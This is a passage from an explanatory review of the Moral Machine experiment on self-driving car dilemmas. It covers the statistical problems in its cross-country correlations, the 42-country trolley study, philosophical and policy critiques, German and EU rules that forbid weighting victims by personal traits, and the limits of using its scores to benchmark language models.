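The correlations also treat each country as an independent case, but neighbouring countries influence each other, and countries with a common history inherit similar institutions and values. If ten Latin American countries share both high inequality and a strong preference for sparing high-status people, they may be closer to one observation than to ten.

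Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how often resemblance between countries produces false correlations. They simulated pairs of national characteristics with no causal connection and tested them with ordinary regressions, which should find a false relationship about 5% of the time. The rate rose as high as 77% when neighbouring countries strongly resembled each other on both characteristics, and as high as 36% when countries with shared cultural ancestry did. Common remedies, such as controlling for latitude, did not solve the problem.

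The researchers then reanalysed twelve published correlations between countries, using models that took account of geographical and linguistic closeness. Half of the results became compatible with no relationship. None of the twelve came from the Moral Machine, but Claessens and colleagues found that countries with shared ancestry tend to have similar GDP per head, inequality and individualism, so the same doubt applies to its correlations. Awad and colleagues reported that their relationships held after controlling for other social, political and economic measures, but such controls do not make related countries independent. The clusters are also evidence that related countries have similar Moral Machine profiles. The stated p-values, such as 0.0008 for the rule of law, are therefore probably too small. The correlations for the rule of law and women's survival would need to shrink the least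 to become compatible with no relationship.

### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

The Moral Machine team later found a similar mixture of agreement and variation in the original trolley problem. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people who had used a separate part of the website. Each person judged three cases in which one death would save five workers:

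- Switch is the standard version, in which a bystander diverts the trolley to a side track.
- In Loop, the bystander also diverts it, but the body of the worker on the side track is what stops the trolley.
- In Footbridge, the bystander pushes a large man in front of it.

On average across countries, 81% of participants accepted the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but acceptance varied widely. Americans accepted sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese participants did, in line with earlier research. But Awad and colleagues point out that the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, while China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones. Studies that compare only these countries may therefore exaggerate the difference between East and West. The same caution applies to the contrast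 between Japan and the United States on the Moral Machine's public site.

The team proposed that people are warier of endorsing sacrifice where lost friends are hard to replace, because others distrust those who endorse it. Across 23 countries, the ease of forming new relationships, known as relational mobility, correlated with acceptance of sacrifice at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2020) reanalysed the data in *Revised analysis shows relational mobility predicts sacrificial behavior in Footbridge* and found that the relationship held only for Footbridge, where it became stronger. In *Reply to Claessens et al*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that endorsing the push in Footbridge may be the only one of the three choices that harms a person socially. The Switch and Loop correlations had thus depended on the choice of statistical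 model, even though the team had controlled for individualism, GDP and religiosity.

The 42-country study also relied on self-selected visitors, about a third of them young, college-educated men. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) supports that study's main finding. It coordinated laboratories in 45 countries, and participants in every country accepted sacrifice more readily in Switch than in Footbridge.

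Researchers still disagree about why the order is so constant. Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this. The order could also be constant because cultures arrived at similar norms. People whom online studies rarely reach may differ more. The review *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that indigenous participants from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for the greater good.

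## What the authors told policymakers and how the results have been used

In their *Nature* paper, Awad and colleagues advise governments and car makers more firmly in some passages than in others. When they present the worldwide results, they write that the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and younger lives may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics, or at least essential topics" for policymakers. In the closing discussion, they call the same three preferences building blocks for a debate and say policymakers may end up rejecting them. They want policymakers to know public opinion, because people will not buy or tolerate cars whose rules they dislike, but they do not want it to be the main basis for policy. They also write that the data are not the "final word on societal preferences", because the visitors selected themselves.

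In a footnote to the supplement, Awad and colleagues say that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others, and do not suggest that cars should discriminate by any of the site's categories. Yet in the main paper's last paragraph, they invite people to decide together what is right and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". This is hard to reconcile with the footnote, and it helps explain why some critics thought the project was a plan to program cars according to a poll.

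In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad and colleagues argue that experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs, and that the site's answers alone are not enough to program a car. Experts might use public opinion to break a tie when they cannot agree, and they would at least know what they have to explain when they decide against the public.

### The German ethics code and the "dual challenge"

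In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published what Awad and colleagues call the first official guidelines on the ethical choices of self-driving cars. Their paper compares the public's preferences with two of the commission's rules.

Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma, and the public agrees. Rule 9 is unclear on whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and "The Moral Machine Experiment" notes that a manufacturer who programmed cars to do this would have strong public support. Rule 9 also prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young.

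According to the paper, a government that gives children no priority must both explain its reasons and handle "the strong backlash that will inevitably occur" when a car sacrifices a child.

Visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, which supports the first half of the challenge. The second half predicts public anger, which the experiment did not measure. Someone who picks the child on a website may still accept a rule that ignores age, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants did. A car that deliberately killed a pensioner might also cause a scandal, given the outrage that De Freitas and Cikara found at cars that target a group. The backlash would take the form that the paper describes only if investigators first established that the car could have saved the child by hitting someone else.

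Similarly, the 2020 article suggests that a rule favouring pedestrians who cross legally over those who cross illegally would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but "may stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and Britain, where the preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians is weaker. But its chart shows no country much below 0.25 on this preference, so visitors in every country shown spared the law-abiding group in roughly 62% or more of the relevant decisions. A somewhat smaller majority for a rule is weak evidence that the rule would cause anger.

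### Objections to using the results in policy

The philosopher John Harris thinks the project confuses what people want with what is right. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he accuses the team of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality and the law, and compares its method to settling whether the world is flat by asking which answer people would prefer. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) points out that the recorded preferences include favouring the fit and wealthy and sacrificing people who are old, overweight or homeless.

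Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, defend the project against Harris. They argue that in a democracy, public preferences may shape new laws as long as those laws respect constitutional rights. Majorities can be wrong, but so can moral philosophers, and research has not shown that philosophers' intuitions are more reliable than other people's. They make an exception for votes by a majority against an identifiable minority, such as a mostly elderly population voting to save the elderly. Older Moral Machine respondents favoured the young as well, which eases a similar concern about the experiment, where most visitors were in their twenties and thirties and favoured the young.

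Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019) propose another answer in *From public preferences to ethical policy*, which is to screen the preferences for bias before they inform policy. The preference for high-status victims would fail immediately, since users dropped it on the sliders, and Awad and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that policymakers would propose acting on it. The preference for the young is harder to judge because users kept it.

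Harris is right that a poll cannot show which rule is correct, but this does not affect the paper's more modest claim that policymakers should know what the public thinks. Some project members went further in 2017 and used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to build a system that decides dilemmas. Harris's objection applies fully to that use of the data. The system, which Furey and Hill (2020) cite in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, learns a model of people's preferences and combines them by a voting rule to select an outcome. Its creators wrote that it could arguably make "credible decisions on ethical dilemmas".

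Harris also argues that the law has already dealt with killing out of necessity. His main example is an English case of 1884, in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate their cabin boy to save themselves and were charged with murder. Paulo and colleagues reply that the sailors acted in an emergency, whereas regulators can write a general rule for cars in advance. They add that German law might excuse the sailors. The killing would still be illegal but would go unpunished, because the law cannot require people to sacrifice themselves. Car makers would have more difficulty using this excuse, because on the conservative reading of German law, only a person whose own life is at stake can claim it, and a programmer is in no danger.

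#### Are the dilemmas too rare to matter?

Awad and colleagues write in their 2020 article that a Moral Machine dilemma can happen on a real road only if a car approaches a crossing at an unsafe speed, its brakes fail, it has no other way to stop, and the pedestrians stand still. The *Nature* paper says nobody knows how often such choices arise, since drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not have noticed them. It argues that society should agree on a rule beforehand, however rare the cases are. The 2020 article adds that a single crash can receive huge media coverage and damage trust in self-driving cars.

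These are good reasons to set some rule in advance, but weaker reasons to choose one that depends on who the victims are. A rule such as "brake as hard as possible and stay in lane" could also be set in advance, and it would not require the car to guess anyone's age.

Paulo and colleagues defend unrealistic scenarios on different grounds. They argue that a thought experiment is informative when people respond differently to two cases that are alike in all but one respect, and that it then matters little whether either case could happen. This argument supports using the Moral Machine to study psychology, but not to guide engineers.

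#### Does the project distract from safety?

Furey and Hill think the project does harm. Human error causes most crashes, so even self-driving cars that made the wrong choice in every dilemma would prevent far more deaths than they caused. They argue that the Moral Machine, by making dilemmas so prominent, has persuaded people that they must choose between a car that protects their family and a moral one. As a result, they say, people put off buying self-driving cars, and more die in crashes that the cars would have prevented.

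They believe this conflict is an illusion that arises because the site shows only cases where saving the most lives seems right. They offer three cases where it does not. The first is the Footbridge case, with the large man. In the second, you can save five strangers only by diverting the trolley onto your own four children. In the third, a car must hit either a passenger wearing a seat belt or one who is not. The belted passenger is more likely to survive, but aiming at that passenger would punish them for being careful.

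Parts of this criticism do not fit the experiment. The site did test whether recklessness counts against a victim by having some pedestrians cross illegally, and visitors were clearly less willing to spare them. Furey and Hill also complain that the project did not control for the order of the dilemmas, but the team had checked and found that order made little difference. The site cannot have created the conflict between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy, because three of its authors had found it in surveys conducted before the launch. The case of the four children does identify a gap, since no character on the site was related to the visitor.

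The team has tested the charge that publicity about these dilemmas puts people off self-driving cars. According to the 2020 article, it compared the attitudes of people who had and had not come across such dilemmas before, and measured the effect of showing them to people for the first time. Neither test found statistical evidence that the dilemmas harmed attitudes towards the cars. This does not rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of news coverage. As evidence of an effect, Furey and Hill cite a sharp rise in interest in the ethics of self-driving cars around 2016 and the Moral Machine's first place in Google searches on the subject. This shows that people were paying attention, which could have made them either more or less willing to buy the cars.

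In the conference talk *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Zsófia Zvolenszky, a philosopher at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, argued that the project drew debate away from how people should share responsibility for what automated cars do, including partly automated cars that a human driver must supervise. She considers this foreseeable because it was "baked into" the questionnaire. She has a point about the wording, since "What should the self-driving car do?" presents the car as the decision-maker and leaves out the manufacturer that wrote the software and the authority that approved it. It is harder to establish whether the whole debate shifted as a result, and German lawmakers, at least, continued to consider responsibility.

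### What regulators did

Germany and the European Union have both followed the ethics code on age rather than public preference. The bill for Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider their relative importance and put human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

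In August 2022 the European Commission adopted a very similar rule in Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Under Annex II, when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The system also may not rank the protection of people outside the vehicle below that of people inside.

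The table compares these rules with the public's preferences. The worldwide AMCEs come from the 2024 chapter by Paulo and colleagues, which gives a figure for every attribute.

| Public preference | AMCE | German ethics code (2017) | German bill (2021) and EU regulation (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | Agrees | Both give human life the highest priority |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | Leaves open | Neither mentions numbers |
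| Younger over older | 0.49 | Prohibits | Both prohibit |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | Prohibits | Both prohibit |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | Prohibits | Both prohibit |
| Female over male | 0.12 | Prohibits | Both prohibit |

The provisions leave much undecided. Crossing against a signal is an action, so it is probably not a "personal characteristic", and neither text specifies whether a car may take it into account. The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the vulnerability of road users. Its examples of vulnerable road users are pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests that the term means people without a car body around them and does not bring age back in. Most importantly, banning certain reasons does not determine what a car should do. Three years after the bill, Paulo and colleagues still described the German treatment of dilemmas as ambiguous.

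Both texts spend far more space on ordinary safety and who is responsible for it. The German bill makes the vehicle's keeper responsible for maintenance and requires a human supervisor to approve unusual manoeuvres and switch the system off when necessary. The manufacturer must assess risks and protect the car against attacks. Keepers must also store data from accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. These records could eventually show how often a car has to choose between victims, which "The Moral Machine experiment" said was extremely hard to estimate.

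The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU rules in March 2026 but left the ban in place. It prepares for the approval of unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, where the earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h while parking. Because a car can usually stop in time at such speeds, the regulation can require them to avoid every collision with road users who cut in or cross their path.

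### A yardstick for language models

Researchers have since used the Moral Machine's results to judge language models. For example, Ng and Kasneci used the site's country scores to audit social robots controlled by language models.

The method needs little adaptation to test a language model. A researcher can generate new dilemmas by the site's rules, give the model written descriptions of the two outcomes and ask it to choose. The researcher can then use the same regression to estimate nine AMCEs from the model's answers and measure how far they are from the human ones.

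A small distance between a model's scores and the human scores is weak evidence that the model has good values, partly because the human scores are averages. On age, a model that always spares the young scores 1 and a model that ignores age scores 0, so the two are almost equally far from the human score of 0.49. The closest match would be a model that spares the young about three times in four, even if it did so for no reason. The data and the ranking have also been public since 2018, so a model may be repeating results from its training text.

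Matching the public can also mean copying preferences that the public does not stand by, such as the one for high status, or that the law forbids a car to act on. Suppose that one model agrees exactly with the worldwide scores, except that it ignores age, status, fitness and gender, as the EU regulation requires of cars. Its distance from the human profile is

√(0.49² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.63

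Suppose a second model matches every human preference except the one for saving more lives, so its choices don't depend on whether a crash kills one person or five. Its distance is 0.51, so by this measure it is the better aligned of the two.
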